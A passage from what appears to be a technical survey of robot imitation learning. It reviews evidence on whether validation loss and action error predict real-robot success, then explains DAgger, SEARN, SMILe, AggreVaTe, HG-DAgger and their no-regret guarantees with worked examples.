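Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared validation results with 930 rollouts on a low-cost robot arm, the SO-101. The arm had to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study used 82 checkpoints from four kinds of policy, most of them tested in ten rollouts:

- ACT predicts a chunk of actions by regression.
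- Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a chunk of actions.
- SmolVLA and π0.5 are pretrained flow policies, also called flow-matching policies.

Cowling trained each policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations. He also trained a second version of Diffusion Policy on demonstrations without the idle moments before the demonstrator's first movement. The four kinds of policy minimise different losses, so the study compared them by action error, the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated joint positions on 25 held-out demonstrations. The average covers all the actions that the robot would execute before observing again.

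For every policy, more demonstrations lowered the action error and raised the success rate. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. The number of demonstrations could therefore explain the link between error and success, with the error adding no information of its own. Cowling tested this by simulating rollouts in which each checkpoint had the average success rate for its number of demonstrations.

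Rank correlation between action error and success:

| Policy | Checkpoints | Measured | Expected from the number of demonstrations | Among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full demonstrations | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

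The measured correlations are all about as strong as differences in the number of demonstrations alone would produce. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds, no correlation differs significantly from zero. This comparison could easily miss a modest relationship, because a success rate from ten rollouts is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

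Across different kinds of policy, those with lower error tended to succeed less, the opposite of the expected ranking. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success across the five rows of the table was +0.90. Diffusion Policy trained on full demonstrations had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

With five policies, an inversion at least this strong would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. The comparison also favours Diffusion Policy, because predictions get worse further into the future and its error covers only the next 24 actions, while ACT's covers 100. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both errors cover 50 actions. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of rollouts and π0.5 in 73 percent.

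### Arms that never start

Most of the difference in success rate between SmolVLA and π0.5 came from rollouts in which the arm never left its resting position. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded in 71 percent of rollouts and π0.5 in 73 percent. Not moving was the most common failure in the study. It occurred in 96 percent of rollouts for Diffusion Policy trained on full demonstrations and 47 percent for SmolVLA, but in none for ACT or π0.5.

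Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal that a policy stays still indefinitely, because the demonstrator always starts moving. The most similar recorded moments are at the beginning, before the demonstrator moves. A policy that stays still predicts these moments correctly, and no recording shows what happens if it remains still after them. Cowling compares this to the inertia problem, in which cars driven by cloned policies stay stopped.

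Removing the idle moments from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Its action error rose slightly, but the two versions used different validation frames, so their errors are not directly comparable. Of four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, one started in all ten rollouts and another in only two. Their action errors differed by about 1 percent.

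Lighting also contributed to the failures, because the rollouts took place in a dimmer room than the demonstrations. The same Diffusion Policy checkpoints, trained on full demonstrations, started in 2 of 50 rollouts in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. The held-out demonstrations were as bright as the training ones, so they could not show this problem either.

Weight averaging may have helped some arms start moving. Cowling trained 11 pairs of models, one in each pair with averaging and one without, and the action errors within each pair differed by at most 1.5 percent. Averaging did not change the success of π0.5, or of Diffusion Policy trained on demonstrations without the idle start. But among Diffusion Policy models trained on full demonstrations, the two with averaging started moving in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for the two without it. With only two pairs, chance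 differences between training runs could also explain this result.

Action error predicted success much better once the SmolVLA arm was moving. It had a correlation of −0.81 with success in the rollouts that started, but only −0.18 with how often the arm started. However, action error was also almost perfectly correlated with the number of demonstrations (−0.95 to −0.99), so the number of demonstrations might predict success in these rollouts about as well.

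### Why the loss can rise while the actions improve

For diffusion and flow-matching policies, validation loss can be misleading even when action error is not. In Cowling's study, every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA model had its lowest validation loss at the first saved checkpoint, and the loss then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times its starting value. Over the same period, action error stayed about level for models trained on few demonstrations and fell by up to 29 percent for those trained on many.

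This can happen because the loss does not measure the error in the final action, which is the one the robot executes. In training, a diffusion policy receives a demonstrated action with random noise added and predicts the noise. The loss averages the prediction error over many noise levels, from barely noticeable to overwhelming.

Suppose the policy has memorised a steering angle of 20 degrees from its training data for a situation where the held-out driver steered 21 degrees. The loss calculation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees to the 21. The policy predicts the noise as if the true angle were 20, so its prediction is off by 1 degree, or two standard deviations. That gives a squared error of 4, whereas always predicting zero noise would give an average squared error of 1. But the steering angle the policy finally produces is only 1 degree off.

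The penalty is even larger at lower noise levels. If the standard deviation is 0.1 degrees, the same 1-degree difference gives a squared error of 100 after dividing by the variance. Long training on a fixed set of demonstrations concentrates the network's predicted probability on the actions it has memorised, which raises the loss on held-out actions. The network may also get better at choosing a suitable memorised action, which lowers the action error.

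Developers who stop training when the validation loss starts to rise would therefore stop far too early. In Cowling's study, this rule would have stopped every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run after a tenth of the planned training, when the action error was up to 41 percent higher than at the end. The study did not test these early checkpoints on the robot, so it does not show how much the rule would have lowered the success rate.

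The chess study did test early checkpoints, in simulation. With 100 demonstrations, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have produced a policy that never succeeded, because the loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates and no model succeeded before about 4,000. The loss then more than doubled by the end of training, while success rose to 10 percent.

Action error fell steadily in the chess study but was a poor guide to success. After about 79,000 updates, the error was between 22 and 24 millimetres for all five training set sizes, while success ranged from 8 to 48 percent. This comparison is imperfect because Kripner and Straka measured error before lowering the learning rate and success afterwards. But the five errors were too close together to rank the training set sizes reliably by success.

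### A search through 67 measures

Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, looked for a better predictor of success among 67 measures, including validation loss, several kinds of action error and the smoothness of the predicted movement. They trained 281 policies of seven kinds to control a five-fingered robot hand and ran about 1,700 trials in which the hand had to grasp a network cable's connector and plug it into a socket.

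With so many measures, some will correlate with success by chance. Abbas and colleagues therefore accepted a correlation only if it remained significant after a correction for the number of tests and kept its sign when they removed any single policy. They also required at least ten checkpoints. Only five measures passed, all in one group of 21 checkpoints that used the same kind of policy to insert the connector.

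The five correlations were between −0.70 and −0.80. All five measures were low when the predicted movement was short, direct and smooth. They were so similar that they amount to a single measure. A policy with jittery predictions tended to hover near the socket without lining up the connector. The same measures did not work for other kinds of policy, and none of the 67 measures predicted how often a policy would pick up the connector.

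Across the 21 insertion checkpoints, validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with success. But Abbas and colleagues used the lowest validation loss from each training run, while the robot ran the final checkpoint. They also held out validation episodes from each policy's own training set, so the policies did not all have the same validation episodes, and some of the difference in loss may reflect easier or harder episodes.

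### What a low error can still show

Imitation loss predicts success far better when policies differ much more in their training data. *WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained 50 policies on 23 simulated kitchen tasks, using five network sizes and between 50 and 2,900 demonstrations per task. All the policies had the same basic design and predicted the same number of actions. Each policy's success was measured in three evaluations of 1,150 episodes, far more than any real-robot study could run. The rank correlation between held-out action error and success was −0.98.

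The amount of data again accounts for much of this correlation. In all 40 comparisons between neighbouring amounts of data, with the same network size and seed, more demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate. When the amount of data was fixed, error predicted success less reliably. With 300 demonstrations per task, the largest network had a higher error than the middle-sized one (0.144 against about 0.132) but succeeded slightly more often (about 50 percent against 48). In another test, giving policies ten past observations instead of five lowered the error but also lowered average success from 50.7 to 48.3 percent. Repeated evaluations of the same policy usually vary by about this much, so these cases show that small improvements in error don't predict success, not that they reduce it.

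Held-out error is therefore useful for checking whether additional demonstrations help, as long as the policies have the same design. Training error is unsuitable for this check. In Cowling's study, models trained on 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but had the lowest success rates. For ACT, success and training loss had a correlation of +0.86, so choosing the lowest training loss would favour policies trained on the least data.

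An unusually high held-out error can also reveal a broken training run, such as one with the wrong list of episodes. Cowling also recommends using action error to decide when to stop training, because it shows when a policy has stopped improving on new demonstrations. The evidence for this use is weaker, since all the robot tests used final checkpoints. In an earlier community experiment that Cowling cites, ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15 percent while its validation loss changed by only 2 percent.

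## DAgger: labelling the states the learner visits

A cloned policy fails in states that the demonstrations don't contain, so an obvious remedy is to add those states to the training data. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which states to add. They depend on the mistakes the policy will make, and its mistakes depend on the data it trains on. As an optimisation problem, the aim is to find the policy with the lowest imitation loss on its own states:

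minimise E_{s∼d_π} [ ℓ(s, π) ]

The policy π appears twice, once as the thing to train and once as the source of the training states.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, gets around this by alternating between driving and training. In each round, the learner drives, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner visited, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far.

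### Earlier methods

Forward training, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, trains a separate policy for each decision, in order. The first policy learns from the states in which episodes start, the second from the states that the first leads to, and so on, with the expert labelling each new batch. Each policy therefore trains on the states it will meet. But a task with T decisions needs T policies, and training can't stop before the last one. In the racing game that Ross and colleagues later used to test DAgger, a lap has about 1,000 steering decisions, so forward training would need about 1,000 policies.

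Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, took a different approach with a method called SEARN. They designed it for tasks such as labelling each word of a sentence with its part of speech, where a program makes one choice at a time and sees its own earlier choices. SEARN starts with a policy that looks up the right answers, which exist for the training data, and moves away from it slowly. Each iteration has three steps:

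1. The current policy labels the training sentences. At each word, SEARN tries every possible label, lets the current policy finish the sentence, and records the resulting loss.
2. A classifier learns to choose the labels that led to low losses.
3. The new policy follows this classifier with a small probability at each decision, and the old policy otherwise.

After the last iteration, SEARN takes the policy that looks up answers out of the mixture. The guarantee requires very small steps, with a mixing probability of 1/T³ over 2T³ · ln T iterations, which is about 2,100 iterations for a word of 8 letters and 9.2 million for an episode of 100 decisions. Daumé and colleagues call these values pessimistic, and in practice they chose the mixing probability on held-out data.

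Ross and Bagnell's SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) applies a similar idea to imitation. Each iteration trains a new policy to copy the expert on the states that the current mixture visits. After n iterations, the expert still makes a share (1 − α)^n of the decisions, for a small α. The final policy leaves the expert out but still picks a trained policy at random for each decision, and some of those policies are bad. With α = 0.1 and 20 iterations, the first trained policy, an ordinary clone, makes 11 percent of the decisions, and the last makes 1.5 percent.

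### The algorithm

DAgger produces a single policy that can be deterministic. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task. Every state it visits goes into a dataset, together with the expert's action.
2. The learner trains a policy on the whole dataset.
3. This policy runs for one or more episodes. In iteration i, the expert's action replaces the learner's with probability β_i at each decision.
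4. The expert labels every visited state with the action it would take there, and these pairs join the dataset.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, for N iterations in all.
6. The developer keeps the policy that does best in validation, ideally the one with the lowest loss on its own states.

The expert labels every state, including those where the learner chose the action, so the learner never trains to copy its own mistakes. DAgger keeps the old data because a policy trained only on the latest batch could get worse at handling states from earlier batches.

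The mixing weight β_i limits the damage from the first few policies, which may make many mistakes and reach states that a better policy would never reach. One choice is to halve the weight in each iteration, β_i = 0.5^(i−1). The simplest choice is to let the expert act only in the first iteration, with β_1 = 1 and every later β_i = 0. The theory requires only that the average of the β_i goes to zero as training continues.

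### One iteration in the car

In the earlier example of a 100-decision drive, the cloned policy has a 1 percent chance of drifting onto the shoulder at each decision. From there it steers into a ditch, and it earns about 64 points out of 100.

Suppose this policy now drives 20 times while an instructor labels every state. The table shows the average number of labels of each kind when the policy makes every decision and when the instructor makes each decision with probability 0.5 (β_2 = 0.5).

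| Who drives | Lane | Shoulder | Ditch | Drives that end in the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner only | 1,270 | 13 | 720 | 63% |
| Learner and instructor | 1,770 | 9 | 220 | 22% |

The instructor labels states on the shoulder with the action that steers back to the lane. If the 13 or so examples are enough to learn this, the retrained policy still drifts once in 100 decisions, but it returns to the lane each time and earns the full 100 points.

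However, fewer than 1 percent of the labels were useful. Labels from the lane mostly repeat the original demonstrations, and those from the ditch are worthless because no action helps there. Letting the instructor make half the decisions avoids more than two-thirds of the ditch labels but loses only about a third of the shoulder labels.

### No-regret learning

The proof that DAgger works comes from online learning, a theory of decisions made in rounds. In round i, the learner commits to a policy π_i. It then sees a loss function ℓ_i, which gives a loss for every possible policy, and it pays ℓ_i(π_i). The loss functions can come from anywhere, even from an opponent who knows how the learner chooses. Nobody can guarantee a low total loss under these conditions, so the theory compares the learner with the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. The average regret after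 N rounds is

γ_N = (1/N) Σ_{i=1…N} ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ_{i=1…N} ℓ_i(π)

A method has no regret if γ_N goes to zero, or below it, as N grows, whatever the loss functions are.

A natural method, known as follow-the-leader, is to choose the policy with the lowest total loss so far, but it can fail badly. Suppose there are two policies, A and B, and in the first round A has a loss of 0.5 and B has a loss of 0. The learner chooses B for the second round, where B has a loss of 1 and A has a loss of 0. A now has the lower total, so the learner chooses A for the third round, where A has a loss of 1 and B has a loss of 0. If this pattern continues, the learner has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, while either policy on its own would have averaged about 0.5 per round.

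Follow-the-leader has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. For example, if the policy is a single steering angle used in every state and the loss is squared error, the leader is the average of all the expert's angles so far. After 100 rounds of equal size, one more round moves this average only about a hundredth of the way towards the average of the new labels, so the leader can't keep jumping back and forth. For strongly convex losses, the average regret after N rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

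DAgger is follow-the-leader, because training on all past data selects the policy with the lowest total loss so far.

### Why one of the policies does well on its own states

Let the loss function in round i be the imitation loss on the states that π_i visits:

ℓ_i(π) = E_{s∼d_{π_i}} [ ℓ(s, π) ]

The regret guarantee holds for any sequence of loss functions, so it applies even though these depend on the learner's own choices. The learner's loss in round i, ℓ_i(π_i), is the loss of π_i on the states it visits itself, which was hard to minimise directly. The learner avoids the circularity by choosing π_i before collecting those states.

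Now let ε_N be the lowest average loss that any single policy achieves over all N rounds. The definition of regret gives

(1/N) Σ_{i=1…N} E_{s∼d_{π_i}} [ ℓ(s, π_i) ] = ε_N + γ_N

The lowest of the N policies' losses can't be above their average, so at least one policy has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it visits.

The performance difference identity turns this into a statement about return. If the loss is at least 1 whenever the learner picks a wrong action, and no wrong action costs more than u, then the best policy π̂ satisfies

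J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ u · T · (ε_N + γ_N)

After on the order of uT iterations, up to logarithmic factors, the regret adds only a constant to the gap. The remaining term, uTε_N, grows linearly with the horizon T if u and ε_N do not grow with T.

The proof shows that at least one policy in the sequence is good, but it may not be the last, so DAgger ends with a validation step to choose one. One can instead pick a policy at random for each episode, because the average loss has the same bound.

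If the expert makes some of the decisions during data collection, the states no longer come from the learner alone. But the probability that the expert acts at least once in an episode is at most Tβ_i, so the expert's effect on the states visited soon becomes negligible when β_i shrinks by a fixed fraction in each iteration.

The guarantee for follow-the-leader requires a convex loss. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee does not apply to most current policies. The proof also assumes unlimited episodes per iteration. With only a few, the guarantee requires a number of iterations of order u²T². For a lap of 1,000 decisions, that is at least about a million laps, although 15 laps were enough in Ross and colleagues' own experiment.

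### When the bound is empty

A developer can measure the ε in the cloning bound T²ε on held-out demonstrations. DAgger's ε_N is instead the error of the best policy in the class on all the states that N successive policies visited, including the bad early policies. These states may be harder to handle than any in the demonstrations. With u = 3 and T = 100, DAgger's bound is lower than the cloning bound only if ε_N is less than about 33 times the cloning error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also cautions that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states and do not guarantee performance from a finite amount of data.

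If one mistake can lose most of the episode's reward, u is of order T and the bound is no better than T²ε_N. In the car example u is 98, so an error rate of 1 percent gives a bound of 98 points out of 100. DAgger still solves the problem, because the retrained policy's remaining errors are drifts that lose no points, but the bound is too loose to show this.

The bound also guarantees little when no policy in the class fits the expert's actions in the visited states. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) simulated a point that has to move to a target. The point weighs four times as much in one region as elsewhere, so the expert pushes it differently there. The expert's path avoids this region. A learner limited to a single linear rule can copy the expert on that path, and cloning converged to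 the expert's performance. DAgger did not, because its early policies entered the heavy region and it then had to fit one rule to two kinds of behavior.

Bad early states can even trap DAgger permanently. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a task of three left-or-right decisions, in which the learner must either always go left or always go right. The expert goes left at the first decision. Three times out of four, this leads to a branch where the expert goes left twice more, but one time in four it leads to a branch where the expert goes right twice. Always going left is the better policy because it averages half an error per episode, while always going right averages one.

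Suppose DAgger starts from a single demonstration, one with the accident. Two of the three labels are "right", so the learner always goes right. This takes it to the right-hand branch, where it collects the same three labels again, so its policy never changes. The chance of this is 25 percent with one initial demonstration and 1.6 percent with five. Cloning finds the better policy if it has enough demonstrations.

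DAgger has no regret in this example. On the states it visited, always going right has an error rate of one in three and always going left has two in three, so DAgger chose the best policy in hindsight. But it never visited the states on which always going left would have had an error rate of one in six.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task, with simple linear models as learners.

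In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the learner steered a kart at fixed speed around a track that floats in space. It saw a 25-by-19-pixel image and chose a steering angle five times a second. A human player supplied the labels, and each iteration added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. Cloning did not improve with more expert laps, which were all very similar. SMILe still fell off about twice per lap after 20 iterations. DAgger almost never fell after 5 iterations and never after 15, which amount to about 50 minutes of driving.

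In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and the learner received a simplified description of the screen. Each iteration added 5,000 labels. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations did not show what to do right next to an obstacle. The other methods eventually learned to get unstuck because they collected labels in those positions.

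Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 iterations of DAgger, Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units when the expert acted only in the first iteration, and 3,030 when β halved each time. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert actions free Mario when he is stuck, so the data contain fewer copies of the same situation. The difference is less than 2 percent, though, and too much expert help slowed learning. With β_i = 0.9^(i−1), performance was still improving when training ended. DAgger also did better than SMILe and every version of SEARN the researchers tried.

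The third task was to read about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time. Accuracy per letter was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
| With the previous letter, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| With the previous letter as the program itself read it (DAgger) | 85.5% |

The expert here is the correct spelling, so labels are available at any state without extra work. A wrong letter lowers the score by at most one point if the expert takes over afterwards, so u is at most 1. DAgger removed about an eighth of the remaining errors. The gain is modest, probably because the previous letter is only a small part of the input. SEARN did about as well with its best setting.

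All three learners were linear, so they probably could not represent the expert. On 100 random grid mazes with a computed expert, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger clearly outperformed cloning when the learner was a linear classifier, but the two were about equal when it was a large decision tree that could represent the expert. This matches the later results of Foster and Song and their colleagues.

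### What the labels cost

The Mario experiment used about 100,000 labels, which was feasible only because a program supplied them. Standard DAgger can still take a lot of computation when the expert is a slow optimisation program that is queried often, as *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes. Most studies in that field label one fixed set of states and never query the expert again.

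When the expert is easy to query and always available, DAgger can need much less training than behavioral cloning. For a simulated robot assembly task, *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) reports that DAgger overtook the best cloned policy after about 20,000 training steps and 1,500 episodes, while the cloned policy had used 500,000 steps and more than 10,000 episodes.

The expert doesn't have to label every state. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, prove that a learner that chooses which states to ask about can need far fewer labels than one trained on whole demonstrations. In the car example, an instructor who labelled only the states on the shoulder would have given 13 labels instead of 2,000.

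Early rollouts can also be dangerous. A policy that ends 63 percent of its drives in a ditch may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. The expert can make more of the decisions to reduce this risk, but the learner then visits fewer of the states where it needs help.

### People who label without being in control

A person labelling for DAgger has to name the right action while the learner is in control, without seeing what that action would have led to. Laskey and colleagues tested how well people do this by having ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts. To label an attempt, they watched a video of it at half speed and marked the correct movement with a mouse.

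With 60 episodes of training data, policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and policies trained with DAgger about 40 percent. To find out why, the researchers asked five of the students to reproduce their own controller movements in the labelling program. The correlation between the original movements and the reproductions was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it.

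Poor labels may be only part of the explanation. The robot's attempts also led to awkward positions that called for backing up or turning sharply, and the DAgger policies had a higher error on held-out examples from their own data (3.4 millimetres against 2.1). The study was a small pilot with two rounds of DAgger, so it doesn't separate the two causes or show what further rounds would have achieved.

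Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a driver who labels in real time while only partly controlling the car perceives a lag, which is likely to make the labels worse. Labelling slowed-down video afterwards avoids the lag, but then the expert's actions cannot be mixed with the learner's, because the expert is not there when the robot moves.

### How much interaction saves

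The original analysis leaves ε_N as an unknown. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, analyses tabular problems, where ε_N is zero because the learner can always represent the expert's policy. Only the regret remains, and the paper shows that it can be as low as about |S|/N after N episodes, where |S| is the number of states.

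With interaction, the gap is therefore at most about u|S|T/N, and no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. Without interaction, the gap can be as large as |S|T²/N, even if every mistake can be corrected with little loss of return. With u = 3 and T = 100, interaction reduces the worst case by a factor of about 33. But if some mistakes cannot be corrected, the gap can grow with T² even with interaction.

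When the learner shares parameters across decisions, cloning already achieves linear growth, and interaction can't reduce the number of episodes in the worst case. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue that this comparison counts the wrong thing, since an expert who labels a whole episode does T times as much work as one who labels a single state. In their version of DAgger, the learner runs an episode, picks one state from it at random and asks the expert about that state only. For a deterministic expert within the policy class Π, the gap after N labels is at most about

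u · T · log|Π| / N

N labels give cloning only N/T episodes, so its gap is at most about R · T · log|Π| / N, where R is the maximum reward per episode. Interaction has the better guarantee if the cost of an interactive label divided by the cost of a demonstration label is much less than R/u, which is about 33 when R = 100 and u = 3.

In the earlier example, where an unfamiliar road comes up in one episode out of n, both methods need about n episodes to find the road. But a demonstration uses T labels in every episode, while the interactive learner needs only one. One label is enough because the expert keeps to the same side throughout. Li and Zhang assume that running the learner is free, which is reasonable in a simulator but less so on a real robot.

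One study compared an interactive learner with behavioral cloning on four simulated walking robots, with episodes of 1,000 steps. On several of the robots, the interactive learner matched or outperformed cloning while using half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

Li and Zhang also show why it helps to begin with demonstrations. In one of their examples, the expert drives along the edge of a cliff and sometimes moves to a safe slope. A mistake on the edge is fatal, while a mistake on the slope leads to a rest area, where a learner stays until the end of the episode unless it knows the way out. The expert never goes to the rest area, so its demonstrations don't show how to leave. An interactive learner that starts without demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned to drive along the edge. One that starts with enough demonstrations to cover the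 edge needs only a few queries to learn the way out of the rest area.

Interaction can also reduce what the learner has to represent. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study learners that cannot represent the expert's policy but can represent its value function, Q_t(s, a), the expected reward from taking action a in state s and then letting the expert take over. Suppose an expert is putting three yellow blocks in a bowl and decides which to pick first by a complicated habit. A policy that copies the expert has to reproduce the habit, but the value function is simple because all three blocks are equally good choices.

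Their algorithm, OVI, never observes a reward. It searches for a policy that, on the learner's own states, scores at most slightly below the expert under every value function the learner can represent. The true value function is one of these, so the performance difference identity implies that the return gap is small. To avoid the circular problem, OVI learns one decision at a time, as in forward training, so the states for each decision stay fixed while the learner trains on it.

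Viano and colleagues prove that this cannot work without interaction, because under the same assumption any offline method needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, OVI achieved higher returns than both cloning and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the number of queries in the bound grows with the fifth power of the horizon, even when the total reward per episode is at most one.

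## Other ways to train on the learner's own states

A DAgger label records the action the expert would take in a state the learner reached. An expert has to label every state, and the labels don't record how much return a different action would lose. Other methods also let the learner act during training but collect a different signal: the return an action loses, a correction from a person who takes over, a learned reward, or a score from a stronger model.

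### Scoring actions by what they cost

Ross and Bagnell designed AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) for cases like the car beside the cliff, where a learner can match the expert almost everywhere and still fail. AggreVaTe trains on the price of each action, V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a), which is the return lost if the learner takes action a and the expert then takes over. In round i, the loss of a policy π is its average price on the states that the current policy π_i visits:

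ℓ_i(π) = (1/T) Σ_{t=1…T} E_{s∼d_{π_i},t, a∼π} [ V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a) ]

If π is π_i itself, the sum is the one in the performance difference identity, so T · ℓ_i(π_i) is exactly the return gap J(π*) − J(π_i). The rest of the proof is the same as for DAgger and shows that the best of the N policies, π̂, satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ T · (ε_N + γ_N)

Here ε_N is the lowest average loss that any single policy achieves over all the states visited, and γ_N is the average regret. DAgger's bound has an extra factor u because DAgger only counts errors, so the proof must assume that every error lowers return as much as the worst one. AggreVaTe doesn't need this factor because its loss is already in units of return.

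In the red-light example, policy A made five harmless steering errors and policy B made one fatal error at the junction. Averaged over the states each policy visits, the loss in return per decision is 0 for A and 0.6 for B. Over 100 decisions, this gives totals of 0 and 60, which match the returns they actually lose.

To estimate these prices, AggreVaTe collects data as follows:

1. It picks a decision t at random and lets the learner drive until then.
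2. At decision t, the car tries some action, which may be random.
3. The expert drives for the rest of the episode, and the program records the reward from decision t onwards.
4. The learner trains on all the examples collected so far. One simple way is to predict the later reward for each action and choose the action with the highest prediction.

The price itself needs no separate measurement, because V_t(s) is the same for every action and does not affect the choice between them.

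AggreVaTe's drawback is that it gets one example from a whole episode, while DAgger gets T labels. In the toy drive with the shoulder and the ditch, the cloned policy makes about 0.6 percent of its decisions on the shoulder, so AggreVaTe would need about 160 drives to collect one example there. DAgger collected 13 in 20 drives. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger to get a reasonable policy and AggreVaTe to refine it. AggreVaTe takes less time when a program can quickly compute the expert's later reward, as in many language tasks with known answers.

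Ross and Bagnell describe a reversed method for cases like the narrow road between two cliffs, where AggreVaTe fails because the learner lacks the expert's skill. Episodes start from states that a good policy would visit, such as those in the expert's drives, and the learner, instead of the expert, drives on after the tried action. The narrow road then scores badly because the learner falls off it. This is already a form of reinforcement learning. Its guarantee is useful only if the starting states closely match those of the policy the learner is trying to equal, since any mismatch can lower the learner's return by up to about T² times the size of the mismatch.

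### Beating the expert by one step

Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, adapted AggreVaTe to neural networks by following the gradient of its loss. Expressed in rewards, and up to a constant factor, the update is the sum over decisions, states and actions of

d_π,t(s) · ∇π(a | s) · Q_t(s, a)

This is the gradient of the return from the first section, except that Q_t measures the reward if the expert, rather than the learner, carries on after the action. The network can update after each batch of episodes and doesn't need to store old data. As with DAgger, the guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

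A learner that trains on how much return each action loses compared with the expert's action can outperform the expert. This loss is negative for actions better than the expert's, so ε_N can be negative too, and the bound then guarantees a return above the expert's once the regret is small enough. If the driver who brakes too early loses 0.1 points at each of ten bends, a learner that corrects only this earns one point more than the driver.

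But the improvement only looks one step ahead. Suppose a shortcut requires two turns that the expert never makes. After the first turn, the expert would drive back to the main road, so the turn appears to waste time and the learner avoids it. Reinforcement learning can find the shortcut because it scores the first turn by what the learner does next.

In simulated control tasks, Sun and colleagues used imperfect trained policies as experts. The learner outperformed them by 25 percent at balancing a pole on a cart, by 5.8 percent at swinging up a two-link pendulum and by 13.7 percent on a walking robot. On the one-legged Hopper it reached 97 percent of the expert's reward. These figures make the learner look somewhat better because they are based on the best policy found so far in each run.

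A test on handwritten algebra compares the training methods better. A recurrent network had to link each symbol to its parent in the equation's structure, and the known answer served as the expert. The same network scored 81.3 percent after cloning, 82.6 percent after cloning followed by reinforcement learning, and 92.4 percent with AggreVaTeD. The dataset had only 400 sets of equations, which favours a method that learns a lot from each one.

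Sun and colleagues also give an example in which an expert's values greatly reduce exploration. The learner walks down a tree, turning left or right at each level, and finds a reward only at the bottom. A tree with 20 levels has about a million states, and a reinforcement learner has to try the branches. If an optimal expert supplies exact values, each episode corrects at least the first wrong turn on the learner's path, so the learner takes a wrong path at most 19 times. The advantage is smaller if the values are noisy estimates, but it is still large.

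### Letting a person take over

People find it hard to express an action as a number, and they give poor labels when they must label every state without being in control. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), Kelly and colleagues let the learner drive until the person decides to take over, and the person keeps control until the car is back in a safe position. The method adds only the actions from these takeovers to the training data. Standard DAgger may switch between the person and the learner at every decision. Kelly and colleagues warn that people who notice they have lost some control tend to overcorrect, as pilots do when an aircraft responds late.

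Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further tests rather than as proof.

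Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a warning threshold. The learner was a group of networks, and the disagreement among them measured its uncertainty. The threshold was the average uncertainty in the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in states above this threshold as when it started in states below it.

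Human gating requires someone to watch all the time and react quickly. It also changes which states get labeled. DAgger's theory averages the loss over all the states the learner visits, but a person labels only those that look dangerous, so the states along a slow drift that nobody notices get no labels.

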